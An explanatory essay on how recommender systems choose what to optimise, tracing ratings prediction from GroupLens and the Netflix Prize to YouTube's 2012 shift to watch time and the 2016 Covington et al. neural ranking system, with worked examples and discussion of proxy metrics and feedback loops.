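# What recommender systems optimise and how it affects their users: YouTube's 2016 system as a case

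## What a recommender optimises and what it can change

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for each user. Recommenders fill YouTube's home page and its "Up next" panel, the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and the rows of titles on Netflix. Unlike a search engine, a recommender doesn't need a query. YouTube said in 2021 that recommendations brought in more viewing on its site than either searches or channel subscriptions.

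Most recommender systems rank items by a score that predicts how a particular person will respond to each one. Engineers choose which response to predict, and the system then shows people more of whatever raises the score. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, describes how YouTube ranked videos by predicted watch time. Researchers, regulators and the companies that run such systems have since argued over the systems' effects on users, and much of the argument depends on a few distinctions that are easy to overlook.

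### How a list comes together

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a sequence of steps that many large platforms share. The platform first removes whatever breaks its rules. A fast, rough model then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring ones go to the top. Many systems finally rearrange the list so that one topic or source does not fill it. At YouTube this happens when a person opens the app. A company director quoted in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* explained that the ranking draws on watch history, the time of day and the device, and differs from viewer to viewer. Each showing of one item to one user is called an impression.

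The predictions rest largely on how similar users engaged with similar posts, which is how the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* summarises the method. The predictions are usually poor for any one person. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%. But the predictions are useful in aggregate, and they draw on a vast amount of data. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped.

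That record is implicit feedback, meaning what users do. Explicit feedback is what they say, in ratings or survey answers. Engagement is the usual word for recorded behaviour that a platform takes as a sign of interest: clicks, time spent, likes, shares, comments. (A like falls somewhere in between, since people press the button to express an opinion, but platforms log and predict it along with the clicks.)

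Recommenders rely on behaviour largely because implicit feedback is plentiful and explicit feedback is scarce. In a line quoted by The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), Covington and colleagues gave this reason, explaining that YouTube rarely learns whether a viewer was truly satisfied, so its engineers model noisy behaviour instead. Behaviour is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can measure directly. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) still describes this as the standard but imperfect assumption behind modern recommenders.

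### Label, score, launch metric and stated aim

"YouTube maximises watch time" can mean at least four things, depending on whether watch time is the label, the score, the launch metric or the stated aim. The label is the recorded outcome that engineers train a model to predict, such as whether a person clicked. The score is the number used to rank recommendations, and it often combines several predictions with different weights. The launch metric is what managers look at when deciding whether to adopt a change. The stated aim is the benefit the company says the system is meant to provide.

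In Facebook's short-video feed, the training label, the score, the measure of success and the stated aim are all different. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers to rate, from one to five, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. The company reduces the answers to two classes and uses them as the label for a small additional model. A "value formula" combines that model's prediction with other inputs to produce the score. Meta judged the change by engagement and by retention, which is whether people keep coming back. Its stated aim is to show people what they genuinely care about.

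The interests a system infers from behaviour can differ widely from those viewers report. Meta had been using rules of thumb to make these inferences. When it checked them against the survey, viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the videos the rules had marked as matching their interests. The new model raised this share to 63.2%.

Managers usually get their launch metrics from an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a system and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, advise companies to choose a single "overall evaluation criterion" that they can measure within about two weeks and that predicts long-term success. Such a criterion is hard to find. If a search engine gets worse, people have to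 type more queries to find an answer, so a team that counted queries would mistake the damage for an improvement. Kohavi and Longbotham prefer to count how often people return.

The length of a test can also change which version looks better. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written with staff from several platforms, distinguishes launch tests of one or two weeks from comparisons that run for six to twelve months against a group of users who never received the new features. It describes a case at Facebook in which a random group of users got a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and for pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, with about 0.4% more impressions, which would have led a team to drop the penalties if it had looked no further, but after two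 years they were less active.

The 2016 YouTube paper, in a passage quoted by Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), describes the ranking objective as generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression, which engineers constantly adjusted based on A/B test results. So whatever YouTube counted as success in those tests also shaped the ranking, even if it wasn't in the model's training data. YouTube's *Search & discovery tips* describes the aim as getting people to watch more videos they enjoy "so that they come back to YouTube regularly", which combines the viewer's interest with the company's.

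### Revealed and stated preferences

The case for ranking by engagement rests on the economic idea of revealed preferences, which are what a person's choices suggest they want, as opposed to stated preferences, which are what they say they want. The two often agree. Somebody who watches twenty minutes of tennis highlights and a few seconds of match analysis probably did want the highlights. But *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that the two can easily differ, as when people reply to a post because it made them angry or keep watching out of temptation.

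Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied. The guest may love chips, or he may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still has something to gain from the session. Sessions get longer when *q* rises, because the content is worth more of the user's time, but also when *p* rises, because the content is harder to put down. A platform that observes only session length will struggle to tell these two causes apart,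 even if it runs careful A/B tests and cares only about its users' happiness.

Surveying users has its own problems. Cunningham and colleagues report that asking users whether a post angers them often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others, and that it is hard to get any answer other than a four or a five on a five-point scale. Few people answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform put the typical correlation between its predictions and real answers at about 0.2, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in real answers. Viewers can also be satisfied with videos that misinform them. In its 2021 account, YouTube concedes that someone may be very happy with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but says it does not want to recommend them.

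### Three videos, three orders

This example, with invented figures, shows how much depends on which number a recommender optimises. Suppose it has three videos to place.

| Video | People who click | Average time watched after a click | Viewers who rate it highly | Expected watch time per impression | Highly rated watch time per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20 seconds | 10% | 4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
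| B | 8% | 600 seconds | 30% | 48 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| C | 5% | 480 seconds | 90% | 24 seconds | 21.6 seconds |

Expected watch time is the click rate multiplied by the average time watched after a click, so people who scroll past count as zero. For B this is 0.08 × 600 = 48 seconds. Multiplying this by the share of viewers who rate the video highly gives highly rated watch time, 48 × 0.3 = 14.4 seconds. This assumes that those viewers watch for as long as the others. YouTube uses a similar measure, called valued watch time, which counts only videos that viewers give four or five stars.

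Ranking by clicks gives the order A, B, C. Ranking by expected watch time gives B, C, A, and ranking by highly rated watch time gives C, B, A. A could be a video with a misleading thumbnail, B a long compilation that people find hard to stop watching, and C a good tutorial with a dull title.

The launch metric matters as much as the score. If engineers replace B with C in the top position, highly rated viewing from that position rises by half, but total watch time falls by half, and a company that decides by watch time will reject the change. The result also depends on the survey, because C stays ahead of B only while more than 60% of its viewers rate it highly. That is hard to rely on if people give fours and fives to almost everything.

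### Four kinds of effect

A change in ranking can affect what people are shown, what they consume, their beliefs, their attitudes towards others and their well-being. Stray and colleagues describe a chain in which the choice of metric leads to a selection of items, users engage with some of them, and over time those items shape the outcomes people care about. Each step needs its own evidence. Researchers can establish what a system shows by recording its recommendations, and what people consume from viewing logs, but studying beliefs, attitudes and well-being mostly requires surveys.

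The effects of a ranking change tend to shrink as they pass from the feed to users' behaviour and well-being. An item that nobody opens changes the feed and little else. In an Instagram experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. They conclude that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A shift of 0.05 would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. An experiment needs more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that size at the usual significance level, so a smaller study that finds no effect is little evidence for or against one.

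Large studies that find no effect also leave some doubt. A 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest, and a video about dieting that is harmless to most people may harm someone with an eating disorder. Experiments on individual viewers also miss the effect of publishers adapting their work to the ranking, because the treatment and control groups both see the adapted work.

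### The alternative, and the user's own demand

An effect is a difference between two situations, so the effect of watch-time ranking on satisfaction, including whether it is good or bad, depends on what it replaces. In the three-video example, a company that switches from click ranking to watch-time ranking raises highly rated viewing in the top position from 0.4 to 14.4 seconds per impression. If the company had been ranking by highly rated watch time, switching to watch-time ranking would lower that figure from 21.6 to 14.4 seconds.

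Researchers compare recommenders with different alternatives, depending on their purpose. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, compares the company's current system with other plausible algorithms. Studies of social media more often use a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the platforms' own "chronological" test feeds usually keep some quality filters and diversity rules, and the normal feed uses much besides predicted engagement. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues add that an algorithm that picks angrier posts than the chronological feed may be exploiting a user's weakness or serving a taste the user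 had no other way to express. They therefore also asked 806 Twitter users which individual tweets they wanted to see.

The same ambiguity arises when someone watches a lot of one kind of video. Kohavi and Longbotham give an example from Microsoft, where Office 365 users who had more crashes were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This was because heavy users both see more crashes and stay longer, not because crashes make customers loyal. Similarly, a keen interest in politics could lead someone both to watch many partisan videos and to be recommended many, without the recommendations having caused the viewing.

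Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, explain that two common research methods each miss something the other records. Panel studies follow real people's browsing and record what they watched, but not what YouTube offered them or what they would have watched without its recommendations. Audits use artificial accounts, or people following instructions, to record what YouTube recommends, but clicks made by rule don't show what a user would choose. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses simulation to show how the two methods can seem to contradict each other. Blindly following recommendations leads to niche, extreme material, but simulated users who choose by their own tastes seldom pick it, and the system may then recommend it less.

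Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate a user's own preference from the recommender's influence. In their main experiment, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One account then continued with that person's actual choices, while the other three followed recommendations by fixed rules. They estimated the user's own preference from the gap in partisanship between what the person watched and what the rules produced. This improves on counting views, but it only measures what happens from the 61st video on. Recommendations change behaviour, and the changed behaviour trains the next recommendations in a feedback loop. Earlier recommendations may therefore have influenced the 60 videos that the accounts copied, and in this design a taste that YouTube had helped to form would count as the viewer's own.

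## From rating accuracy to watch time, 1994 to 2015

Early recommenders mostly predicted ratings. A user rated some items from one to five, the software predicted their ratings for the rest, and researchers judged it mainly by how accurate those predictions were. YouTube, which had far more viewing records than informative ratings, instead ranked videos by popularity, then by what people watched together and clicked on, and from 2012 by watch time.

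### Filling in the missing ratings

*GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a recommender for Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups that carried about 100 megabytes of messages a day. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and a server used the scores to predict how much other readers would like them. This approach is called collaborative filtering. The paper pictured the ratings as a matrix with a row for each article and a column for each reader. Most cells are empty because nobody reads everything, and the server fills them in with predictions.

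To predict one reader's score for an article, the server first compares that reader with each of the others on the articles both have rated, and computes a correlation between −1 and 1. It then checks how far each of the others scored the new article above or below their own average. It averages these deviations, weighted by the correlations, and adds the result to the first reader's average:

predicted score = reader's average + Σ (correlation × other reader's deviation) ÷ Σ |correlation|

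Suppose two readers agree perfectly, but one uses only the scores 3 to 5 and the other only 1 to 3. A 5 from the generous reader then predicts a 3 from the strict one. Readers who reliably disagree are also useful, because their ratings are negatively correlated, so one person's dislike predicts the other's approval.

The method works only if people who agreed in the past go on agreeing. Resnick and colleagues accepted that past agreement would sometimes mislead, but they expected most preferences to be "fairly stable over time". They mainly tested algorithms by deleting known ratings from the matrix and measuring how well each algorithm predicted them. They noticed that ratings collected under one algorithm are a biased test of another, because readers choose articles partly by the predictions they see. A different algorithm might have led the same readers to other articles they would have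 liked. So for their next trial, they asked every participant to read and rate a whole set of articles. They put off testing whether people preferred to read Usenet with GroupLens or without it.

Some of the later disputes about recommenders already appear in this 1994 paper. The reading software recorded how many seconds people spent on each article, although the servers did not use these times. Resnick and colleagues saw that a few bad early ratings could keep an article from readers who would have enjoyed it. They also wondered whether readers who relied on like-minded people would split into isolated "tribes".

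### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million dated ratings, which roughly half a million customers had given to 17,770 films. These were little more than 1% of the almost nine billion ratings possible if every customer had rated every film. Netflix held back another 2.8 million ratings for scoring. Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that teams could upload predictions once a day and see their score on one part of these ratings, the quiz set, while only Netflix knew their score on the rest, the test set, which decided the prize.

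The score was the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( Σ (r − p)² ÷ n )

Here *r* is the rating a customer gave, *p* is the predicted rating, and the sum runs over all *n* ratings in the set. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. Four predictions that each miss by one star have an RMSE of 1, and so do three exact predictions and one that misses by two stars.

| Method | RMSE, in stars |
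|---|---|
| Predict each film's average rating | 1.0540 |
| Cinematch, Netflix's own system | 0.9525 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine (a kind of neural network) | 0.8990 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.8914 |
| Blend of those two models | 0.88 |
| Winning entry, 2009 | 0.8567 |

*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives a typical error of about 1.05 stars for predictions based on film averages. For Cinematch, it gives 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set. The contest took nearly three years and attracted 40,000 teams from 186 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix awards $1M prize to recommendation wizards, announces 2nd contest* (2009). The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, improved on Cinematch by 10.06%. Its entry arrived 24 minutes before the close, according to Netflix's announcement, quoted in *$1M Netflix Prize goes to BellKor's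 Pragmatic Chaos* (2009). Together, Cinematch and the contest had cut the typical error from about 1.05 stars to 0.86.

Yehuda Koren, one of the winners, explained how such models work in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009). He starts with a baseline prediction. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than average and a critical customer called Joe usually gives 0.3 less, the baseline for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. Matrix factorization adds a term for how well the customer and film match. The model describes each film by a list of numbers, which may correspond to something recognisable, such as the amount of action, or to nothing anyone can name. It describes each customer by a list of the same length. To get the match term, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training finds numbers that make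 the squared errors on known ratings small, with a penalty on extreme values.

A contest of this kind tests how well teams can predict tastes that users already have. Customers had already given the ratings that Netflix used to score the teams, so no submission could change them. Two algorithms with the same RMSE might still, once in use, lead people to different films and, in time, to different tastes.

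Koren believed that tastes change over time. The average rating in the Netflix data jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004, and his model let each customer's preferences and rating habits drift. He discussed causes of drift such as new products, holidays and changes in the family, but his model did not account for recommendations changing people's tastes. He did not try to forecast future changes in taste, which he thought would be useful but too difficult.

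Koren commented on Lemire's 2007 blog post *Collaborative Filtering*, whose full title adds that static data sets are not enough. He agreed that the feedback loop makes a recommender an active part of the system it has to judge. He used to worry more, he wrote, that a film's average rating describes only the people who chose to rate it, who are more likely than others to like it. In a later post, *Recommender systems* (2008), Lemire warned that people would rate different items, and rate them differently, under a different recommender. He thought the effect might be large or small. Nobody could find out from the contest data, because they didn't record what the same customers would have done under another system.

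### Early objections

An experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, had already shown that predictions can change ratings. Dan Cosley and colleagues published it in 2003 as *Is seeing believing?*, and Sami (2009) summarises the design in *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a lecture for a University of Michigan course. The researchers randomly raised some of the predicted ratings that the site showed its users, lowered some and left others unchanged. The ratings people then gave moved in the direction of the change. When people rated a film a second time, they gave the same rating about 60% of the time, and more often if they saw an accurate prediction first.

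Showing users a predicted rating can change the rating they give, which makes accuracy a weaker test of the system. Suppose a user would have given a film three stars, but the site displays a prediction of four and the user settles on three and a half. The measured error falls from one star to half a star, though the system has no more information about the user than before. The system then uses the altered rating to predict other people's ratings.

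People may move their ratings towards a displayed prediction without any change in taste, because they treat the number as a hint about how to use the scale. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on this question. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after viewing, so they didn't have to rely on distant memories. Their ratings still moved towards the displayed predictions. This makes it less likely that the effect Cosley and colleagues found came only from how people remember old films. But both studies measured ratings, so neither could show whether people went on to want different things.

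Another objection was that accuracy is the wrong goal even when researchers can measure it well. In *Being accurate is not enough*, McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) wrote that the narrow focus on accuracy had been misguided and even "detrimental to the field", because the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful. Their arguments were informal, and they proposed evaluating recommenders from the user's point of view. Sami's lecture gives some reasons to do so. An accurate prediction doesn't help if the person has already seen the film, a list can contain only one narrow category of film, and in some studies users preferred lists that scored worse on the standard measures.

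Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on the few items a system recommends. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 2023 and 2024, when MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. The paper compared 551 of these guesses with the ratings the members later gave. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with those ratings, against 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger models that the researchers trained. Among the films that MovieLens ranked in a member's top hundred, its predictions put pairs of films in the right order 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while the members' guesses did so 70% of the time. The members who answered were unusual, since 98.8% of the prompts got no reply. The result still suggests that, even in the task rating prediction was designed for, users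 know things about their tastes that their past ratings don't contain.

These objections didn't quickly change how researchers tested their systems. In 2012, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues wrote in the preface to a workshop on evaluation that measuring error in predicting held-out ratings was still by far the dominant offline test. They also reported a general consensus that this test was far from enough, since people receive a list of items rather than predicted ratings.

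Netflix itself had moved on by then. In *Big & Personal* (2013), an account from inside the company, Amatriain calls RMSE a "proxy question" that Netflix chose because it was easy to evaluate. The company adopted the two best models from the contest's first year, after adapting them to handle more than five billion ratings instead of 100 million. It did not use most of the winning entry, a blend of hundreds of models, because the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering work. People's inconsistent ratings also limit how accurate any prediction can be, and Amatriain says this limit was fairly close to the accuracy needed for the prize.

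*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) explains that when Netflix sent DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched one. Streaming gave the company a record of what people played, when, on which device and how intensively, along with the recommendations they ignored. Netflix began to choose between algorithms using A/B tests that measured whether members kept their subscriptions and how much they watched. Like YouTube, it replaced ratings with viewing as its main evidence, although it earned money from monthly fees and YouTube from advertising.

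### YouTube before watch time

When YouTube started to build its recommendation system in 2008, its home page showed everyone the most popular videos. YouTube says few people watched them, and most viewing came from searches and links shared elsewhere. Predicting ratings on the site's five-star scale was not a promising alternative, because nearly all the ratings were fives. YouTube replaced the scale with like and dislike buttons in 2010.

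James Davidson and other Google engineers described the first personalised system in *The YouTube Video Recommendation System* (2010). Its central idea was co-viewing: two videos are related if people often watch both in the same session. The engineers counted these joint viewings, usually over a day, and divided by the popularity of the two videos:

relatedness = joint viewings ÷ (viewings of the first video × viewings of the second)

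Without dividing by total views, the system would treat the most popular videos as related to everything. Suppose people who watch a certain guitar lesson also watch a hit song 500 times and a second guitar lesson 100 times. If the song has a million views in total and the second lesson has 20,000, the second lesson counts as ten times as closely related as the song (100 ÷ 20,000 against 500 ÷ 1,000,000). The system started with the videos a person had watched or liked, then collected the videos related to them and the videos related to those. It ranked the results by general quality and by fit with the person's history, and limited how many could come from one source.

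Davidson and colleagues judged changes mainly by A/B tests. They tracked the click-through rate, a "long" click-through rate that counted only clicks that led to watching a substantial part of the video, the length of the session, the time until the first long viewing, and the share of users for whom the system could produce recommendations. None of these measures involved asking viewers what they thought of a video. The engineers evidently already distrusted plain clicks, since they counted long ones separately. Over three weeks, people clicked on the personalised recommendations about twice as often as on the list of most-viewed videos.

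### The change of 2012

Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who wrote the company's 2021 account, dates the lesson about clicks to 2011. He gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of that year's Wimbledon. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail advertise match footage, but it shows somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan tries a recommended video, finds another person talking, and keeps clicking until some footage turns up. If that takes five attempts, a system that counts clicks records five successes, but it would have recorded only one if it had offered the right video at once. Ranking by clicks therefore favoured misleading thumbnails, and the system could even score higher when it failed to find what people wanted.

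YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Goodrow writes that the company thought giving viewers more value was more important. Eric Meyerson, who was in charge of communication with video creators, explained the decision to them that August in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. He wrote that the old features had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching. YouTube would now favour videos that led to more viewing overall, including whatever the person watched next. It took an increase in viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found.

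The fall in views shows that the change was large and that YouTube was willing to accept a drop in a figure that the public and its advertisers could see, but it doesn't show how much viewers gained. Views would fall if people stopped opening videos that disappointed them, but also if the system steered people towards longer videos, because an hour fits twenty three-minute videos but only six ten-minute ones. Telling these explanations apart would require figures on viewers' satisfaction before and after the change, which Goodrow's account doesn't include.

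Other companies were coming to similar conclusions about clicks. At Yahoo, Xing Yi and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Clicks* (2014) that a news site should learn from dwell time, the time a reader stays on an article after clicking. People spend longer on a long article than on a set of photographs, and longer at a desktop computer than on a phone, so the researchers compared each visit with others of the same kind. A plain total of minutes doesn't correct for these differences. In the same year, Facebook began using the time people spent on linked pages to demote clickbait.

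Park, Naaman and Berger (2016), in *A Data-driven Study of View Duration on YouTube*, tested how closely viewing time follows other signs of approval. They used 1,125 randomly sampled videos, for which YouTube published total viewing time, and 1,814 viewings by 158 people who had installed a browser extension that timed them. In both sets, people watched a larger share of videos that had more likes per view. Among the random videos, an increase of one standard deviation in likes per view went with a share about nine percentage points higher. This supports YouTube's view that watch time is some indication of value. But people also watched a larger share of videos with more negative comments, by about two points in each set. The study couldn't establish causes, but Park and colleagues suggested that videos which arouse anger or anxiety may also be more gripping. Ranking by watch time would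 not distinguish that kind of attention from enjoyment.

### A billion hours a day

Watch time soon became the target for the whole company. In 2012 YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the 2012 level. YouTube reached it in October 2016. John Doerr, an investor who had introduced Google to a method of setting measurable goals, tells the story in *Measure What Matters* (2018), partly in Goodrow's words.

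Doerr's book also records the reasoning behind the goal. Goodrow imagined two videos on how to tie a bow tie, a one-minute explanation and a ten-minute version full of jokes. He wanted YouTube to recommend the longer one because he thought someone who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video is happier than someone who watches all of a one-minute video. Colleagues who worked on Google's search engine disagreed. Goodrow may well be right about viewers who want entertainment, but a viewer in a hurry is better off with the short video, which scores lower on watch time because it solves the problem quickly.

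The goal affected much more than the ranking of videos. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, report that YouTube rebuilt its service and business model around watch time from 2012, and that it used such company-wide metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid its staff. A spokeswoman told them the change was meant to reduce clickbait. It also suited the business, since YouTube earns most of its revenue from advertising and does best when many people watch for a long time. When people watch longer because the videos are better, both the company and the viewer benefit, so the two motives are hard to separate from the outside.

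Video makers had good reason to make their videos longer. In the random sample that Park and colleagues studied, viewers watched 49% of a typical video. For videos one standard deviation longer, on a logarithmic scale, the share fell to about 34.4%. A longer video still collects more minutes per view if it is at least 1.42 times as long as the shorter one, and lengths on YouTube vary by much more than that. Animators, who may need weeks to produce a few minutes of film, complained that the new ranking put them at a disadvantage, while people who recorded themselves playing video games could publish half an hour every day. YouTube also gave makers another incentive by letting videos of ten minutes or more carry advertisements in the middle, so it's difficult to say how much of the lengthening was due to the recommender.

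### Better than clicks, with faults of its own

Watch time was clearly better than clicks at discouraging misleading thumbnails. Ranking by clicks barely penalises a misleading thumbnail, because the click has already counted by the time the viewer notices. Under watch-time ranking, a video that people abandon after a few seconds gets almost no credit. This argument doesn't depend on trusting the company's motives, and it is consistent with the association Park and colleagues found between likes and viewing time.

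Watch time also counted viewing that people later regretted. Goodrow writes that "not all watchtime is equal" and admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. A long session could mean that the videos were worthwhile or that they were hard to stop watching, as in the model of impulsive and reflective selves by Kleinberg and colleagues. Critics inside and outside YouTube told Bergen and Shaw that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Their claim is based on testimony rather than measurement, and offensive videos had also found audiences when YouTube ranked videos by clicks.

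YouTube never relied on watch time alone. From 2011 it used classifiers, which are models that sort videos into categories, to keep racy or violent videos out of its recommendations. In 2015 it noticed sensational tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. In Doerr's book, Goodrow recalls that watch time fell by half a percent in the first three weeks. But YouTube reports that over two and a half months, demoting such videos raised watch time by 0.5% compared with placing no limits on them. In this case, even a company that cared only about total viewing would have gained by showing people less of what they were quickest to watch, but it would have needed a test longer than three weeks to find out. Goodrow's late nights are a harder case, because a viewer who regrets an evening on YouTube may still come back the next day. The ranking model that Google's engineers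 published in 2016 was trained on minutes watched, which count the same whether or not the viewer regrets them.

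## How the 2016 YouTube system worked

Covington, Adams and Sargin presented YouTube's system at a conference on recommender systems in 2016. It used a separate neural network for each of its two main steps. The candidate generation network picked a few hundred videos from the millions on the site, and the ranking network estimated how long the viewer would watch each one.

The two networks have different objectives. The candidate generation network predicts which video a person will watch next, and only the ranking network takes viewing time into account. A video that someone would watch for an hour won't reach the ranking stage if the candidate network doesn't pick it.

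A neural network of this kind is a stack of layers. Each inner layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, sets any negative sum to zero and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's predictions fit the records of past behaviour. YouTube's models had about a billion adjustable numbers, and the engineers trained them on hundreds of billions of examples.

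### From millions of videos to a few hundred

Covington and colleagues treat candidate generation as a classification problem in which every video is a class of its own. Given a user's history and circumstances at some moment, the network has to say which of the millions of videos that user watched next. It describes the user by a list of numbers, *u*, and each video by another list of the same length, *v*. Engineers call these lists embeddings. As in matrix factorization, the products of corresponding entries add up to a measure of how well the user and the video match. A formula called the softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to one:

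probability of watching video *i* = exp(*vᵢ* · *u*) ÷ Σ exp(*vⱼ* · *u*)

The dot stands for that sum of products, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every video *j* that the network can choose. Suppose there are only three videos, each list has two numbers, and the user's list is (2, 1). A guitar lesson with the list (1, 0) gets a match of 2, a concert with (0, 1) gets 1, and a cookery video with (1, −2) gets 0. The exponentials of these are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. In the engineers' experiments, each list had 256 numbers and the network chose among a million videos.

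Matrix factorization, which YouTube had used before, learns one fixed list of numbers for each user. The new network computes this list from the user's recent activity every time it makes a recommendation. Google's *Deep neural network models*, part of a course for software developers, explains that this makes the network a generalisation of matrix factorization. The network can also easily take in facts such as a person's age or country, which the older method can't readily use.

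The network receives a user's watch history as a set of videos, up to 50 of them in the experiments. It looks up each video's embedding and averages them. It does the same with up to 50 recent searches, after splitting each search into single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The network also receives the user's region, device, age, gender and login status, which help most with new users, who have little history.

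Averaging worked better than the other ways of summarising a history that the engineers tried, such as adding the lists up or taking the largest number in each position. It is still crude, because it ignores viewing order. Someone who watched ten chess videos and then ten cookery videos gets the same average as someone who alternated between the two.

Training raises the probability the network gives to the video the person watched. Calculating this probability exactly would require going through millions of videos for each of the hundreds of billions of examples. Instead, the engineers compared the watched video with a sample of several thousand others and used weights to correct for the sampling, which made training more than 100 times faster. The network needs these other videos as negative examples, in addition to the positive ones. Google's *Softmax training* illustrates this with videos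 in different languages. A network that saw only positive examples could learn to group the videos within each language correctly but still, by chance, give a Spanish video and a Korean one almost the same list of numbers. It would then recommend the Korean video to someone who watches only in Spanish.

When somebody opens YouTube, the system has a few tens of milliseconds to respond. It only has to find the most probable videos, which it can do without calculating their probabilities. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every video, and a better match always has a larger exponential, so the most probable videos are the ones that best match the user's list. Approximate nearest-neighbour algorithms search for these without checking every video. They may miss a few good matches, but the choice of algorithm made little difference in live tests.

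### Which viewing the network learned from

Viewers gave few opinions, particularly on obscure videos, so the engineers trained the candidate network on watches and counted a completed video as a positive example. A video gains nothing when people start it and give up, which puts videos with misleading titles at a disadvantage even before ranking begins. The rule may also favour short videos, since Park and colleagues found that people watch a smaller share of longer ones. The YouTube paper doesn't specify how much of a video someone had to watch for it to count as completed.

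The training data covered all viewing of YouTube videos, even those embedded on other websites. If the engineers had used only the viewing that followed recommendations, the network would have learned mainly from its own earlier recommendations, and new videos would have had trouble getting recommended. Using all viewing means that when people discover a video through a search or a friend's link, the network can soon suggest it to others with similar histories. This weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it, because the data still includes viewing that came from recommendations. The ranking network is more exposed to the loop because it learns from impressions, which are instances of YouTube showing a video to someone.

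Every user contributed the same number of training examples, so that a small group of very active users would not dominate the training and skew other people's recommendations towards that group's habits. Covington and colleagues report that this rule improved the results of live tests, but they describe it only for candidate generation. In ranking, a click that led to an hour of viewing counted sixty times as much as one that led to a minute.

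The engineers also had to decide which watch the network should predict. Many recommenders at the time hid a random item from a user's history and predicted it from all the others, including items the person had come to later. YouTube's engineers picked a watch and gave the network only what the user had done before it. The difference matters because people watch many things in a particular order. They usually watch the episodes of a series in sequence, and often start with a genre's most popular artists before moving on to lesser-known ones. A network trained on randomly hidden watches could suggest episode three to someone who has just finished episode four. Predicting the next watch did better in A/B tests. It also teaches the network the order in which earlier viewers watched videos, which it uses to recommend what new viewers might watch next.

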